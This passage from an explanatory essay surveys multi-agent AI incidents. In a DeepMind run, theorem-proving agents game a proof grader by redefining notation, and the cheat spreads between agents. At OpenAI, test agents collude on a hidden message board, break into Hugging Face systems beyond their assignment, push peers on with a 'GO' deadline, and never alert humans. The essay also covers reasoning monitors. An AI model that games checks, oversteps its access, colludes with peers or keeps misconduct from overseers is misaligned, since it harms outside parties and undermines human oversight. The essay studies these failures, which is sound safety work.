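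Srinivasan and colleagues also had teams write consulting proposals for requests that ranged from cutting hospital costs to evading sanctions. Proposals from teams running on Opus 4.1 were less ethical than a single agent's, according to another Claude model that graded them. Adding an independent ethics lead raised the teams' score above the single agent's.

Developers often want agents to stay within their assigned part, since an agent that takes on extra work without permission can also cause harm. Making an agent the safety lead lets it protect people without overstepping, because protecting them becomes part of its assignment.

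### Google DeepMind's theorem provers

In an experiment at Google DeepMind, agents objected to cheating without anyone giving them that job. *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (Paglieri et al., 2026), which Clark summarises in *Import AI 472*, describes the experiment. The researchers set 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro to work on 71 mathematical problems, some of them unsolved. The instructions required genuine proofs and included a warning that the system would detect cheating and give no credit for it.

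The agents could post on a public board, message each other privately and read all accepted proofs in a shared library. They solved 37 problems correctly in about the first hour. One agent then found a way to fool the automatic grader by redefining mathematical notation. Accepted cheats appeared in the library, other agents copied the trick, and within 27 minutes the grader had accepted cheats for the remaining 34 problems.

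Paglieri and colleagues sorted the agents into four groups:

| Group | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| Cheated without hesitation | 9% |
| Hesitated, then cheated | 5% |
| Refused and objected | 24% |
| Never learned of the cheat | 62% |

Among the agents that knew about the cheat, 24 objected to it and 14 used it. These numbers come from one run, and if the cheat had spread more slowly, the other 62 agents would have had time to object or use it too.

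Some agents that changed their minds reasoned that the warning must be a bluff, because the grader kept accepting false proofs. Others gave up on honest work after cheats took the problems they were working on. A solved problem left the pool, so an honest agent could spend a long time on a proof and get nothing.

One objector warned its peers privately, filed bug reports demanding disqualifications, and wrote in its research journal that it would stop proving theorems until the organisers restored integrity. Another protested on the public board. A third asked the organisers to take credit away from the cheats and reopen the problems. Several of the objectors also proposed technical fixes for the grader, as did some of the agents that had cheated.

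None of this stopped the cheating. The objectors left useful reports of the flaw, but nobody was watching the feedback channel while the agents worked. The agents also had no way to challenge a proof, remove it from the library or penalise whoever had submitted it. Vaid's results on warnings suggest that the objections also failed because the grader had already accepted the cheats.

The boycott could not hold back the cheating provers because, unlike the selfish farms in Chassang's farming game, they did not need help from the agents that refused to work. Objectors that stopped working only left more problems for the cheating agents. If an operator had then copied the agents with the most accepted proofs, cheating would have become more common and protest less common.

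### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents had less support for objecting and much more at stake. In July 2026, the company was measuring how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. It intended the agents to work separately, but they found a way to exchange messages on an improvised board and used it to help each other cheat. They eventually gained access to parts of Hugging Face's systems.

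*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports findings from six days at OpenAI. The company had started tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 took part on the message board, and about 700 of those joined the intrusion. Most of the activity came from one internal research model, while GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5%, according to a shorter summary with the same title (Greenblatt, 2026).

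Participation rose after visible success, much as copying did in Vaid's experiments. Of the agents on the board at the height of the intrusion, about 20% were taking part before one of them confirmed a way in. The share then rose quickly to over 90%. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 were trying to learn how the test was graded. An AI classifier also found that 25 were acting partly because another agent had assigned them a task, and 21 partly to help their peers.

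Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible or nearly so. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents often recognised that the intrusion went beyond their assignment. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

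OpenAI describes a few agents that read the board, judged the activity unethical and declined to take part, and others that took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. Some set narrower limits. One agent avoided shutting down or deleting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risks, but kept using the access it had gained illegitimately.

Peers could stop an agent from misbehaving or encourage it to continue. One agent proposed emailing a real person to ask for access to a dataset and asked the other agents to consent or veto. A second agent vetoed the email as manipulation of somebody outside the test, and the first complied. In another case, an agent paused because it recognised that its next step would be unauthorised. A peer then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the agent continued as if it had received permission.

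No agent alerted a human. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. Some of these agents decided that reporting was not their task, and others saw no obvious way to do it. Some took their concerns to the message board instead, although its members were the ones breaking the rules.

The agents also made sacrifices for each other. Coordinators recruited agents that had little working time left, or little hope of passing the test, for experiments likely to ruin those agents' chances. When one volunteer hesitated, another agent pressed it to keep its promise because the result could help hundreds of others. This was a clear example of cooperation among copies, and it helped a group that was harming outsiders.

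It is uncertain how far the agents corrupted each other. Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The investigators' transcripts also came only from agents that had found the board, so they provide little evidence about the thousands that never did. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) notes that much of the analysis relied on AI tools, which sometimes missed evidence or confidently got things wrong.

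The test also left out many of OpenAI's usual safeguards. In later trials, the company found that adding the standard ChatGPT instructions and software could make the model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. The agents' behavior on the board is therefore weak evidence of how the same model would treat ordinary users.

Behaviour that starts as imitation can become part of a model. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating and unauthorised messages between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model, and that training rewarded some of the cheating. Any agent that runs on the resulting weights can inherit the tendency without seeing a message board.

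### Whether agents of the same model police each other

These cases mainly measure whether agents follow rules, which is different from caring about people. An agent may give people's welfare great weight or none, whether or not it cheats on a programming test. The cheating in Vaid's experiments and at Google DeepMind hurt nobody outside the test. The sepsis task comes closer to measuring care, but the patients were only records, and a team that treated more of them would not have lost any resources or copies of its own. The vetoed email and the decision to spare Hugging Face's machines involved real people but are isolated cases.

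Agents can recognise misconduct by other agents of the same model. When Vaid had gpt-5.6-luna review code from agents running on that model, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. That detection rate would have been far more than enough for policing if rejection had also removed each cheat from view, as when a honeybee worker eats an egg she rejects. But the rejected code stayed in the shared file, and 59 of the 172 agents that read it went on to cheat.

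Some of those 59 agents would have cheated anyway, and the experiment had no comparison group with an empty file. But even if seeing the cheat influenced only half of them, or about 17% of readers, a rejected cheat that six agents could read would still lead to about one new cheat. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats stops the spread.

Agents with identical weights can react differently. The agents that objected and those that cheated at Google DeepMind all ran on the same model, but they had seen different things and lost different problems to their rivals. This gives some support to Hinton's idea of AI mothers restraining a rogue one, because a few copies can be bad without all the others being bad. It also means that an operator can't count on one copy to object just because another did.

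Agents on the OpenAI message board also policed each other, but mostly to protect their joint project, much as clonal raider ants attack nestmates that disrupt the colony. They developed rules for who could change shared files, when others had to wait and who could veto a plan, and some began signing messages to prevent impersonation. With rare exceptions such as the vetoed email, these rules did not protect the people whose systems the agents had entered.

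The agents at Google DeepMind had an explicit ban on cheating and a place to report it, while agents on the OpenAI board often saw no way to reach a human. That may partly explain why protest was much more common at Google DeepMind, though the models and tasks also differed. A monitored reporting channel would at least have given the objectors a chance to stop the cheating.

Anderson recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from a different family, because whatever misleads one copy may mislead the others. This monitor also doesn't need permission from the group it watches. OpenAI had systems that read its models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run them on this test. The company estimates that the current version of these systems would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.
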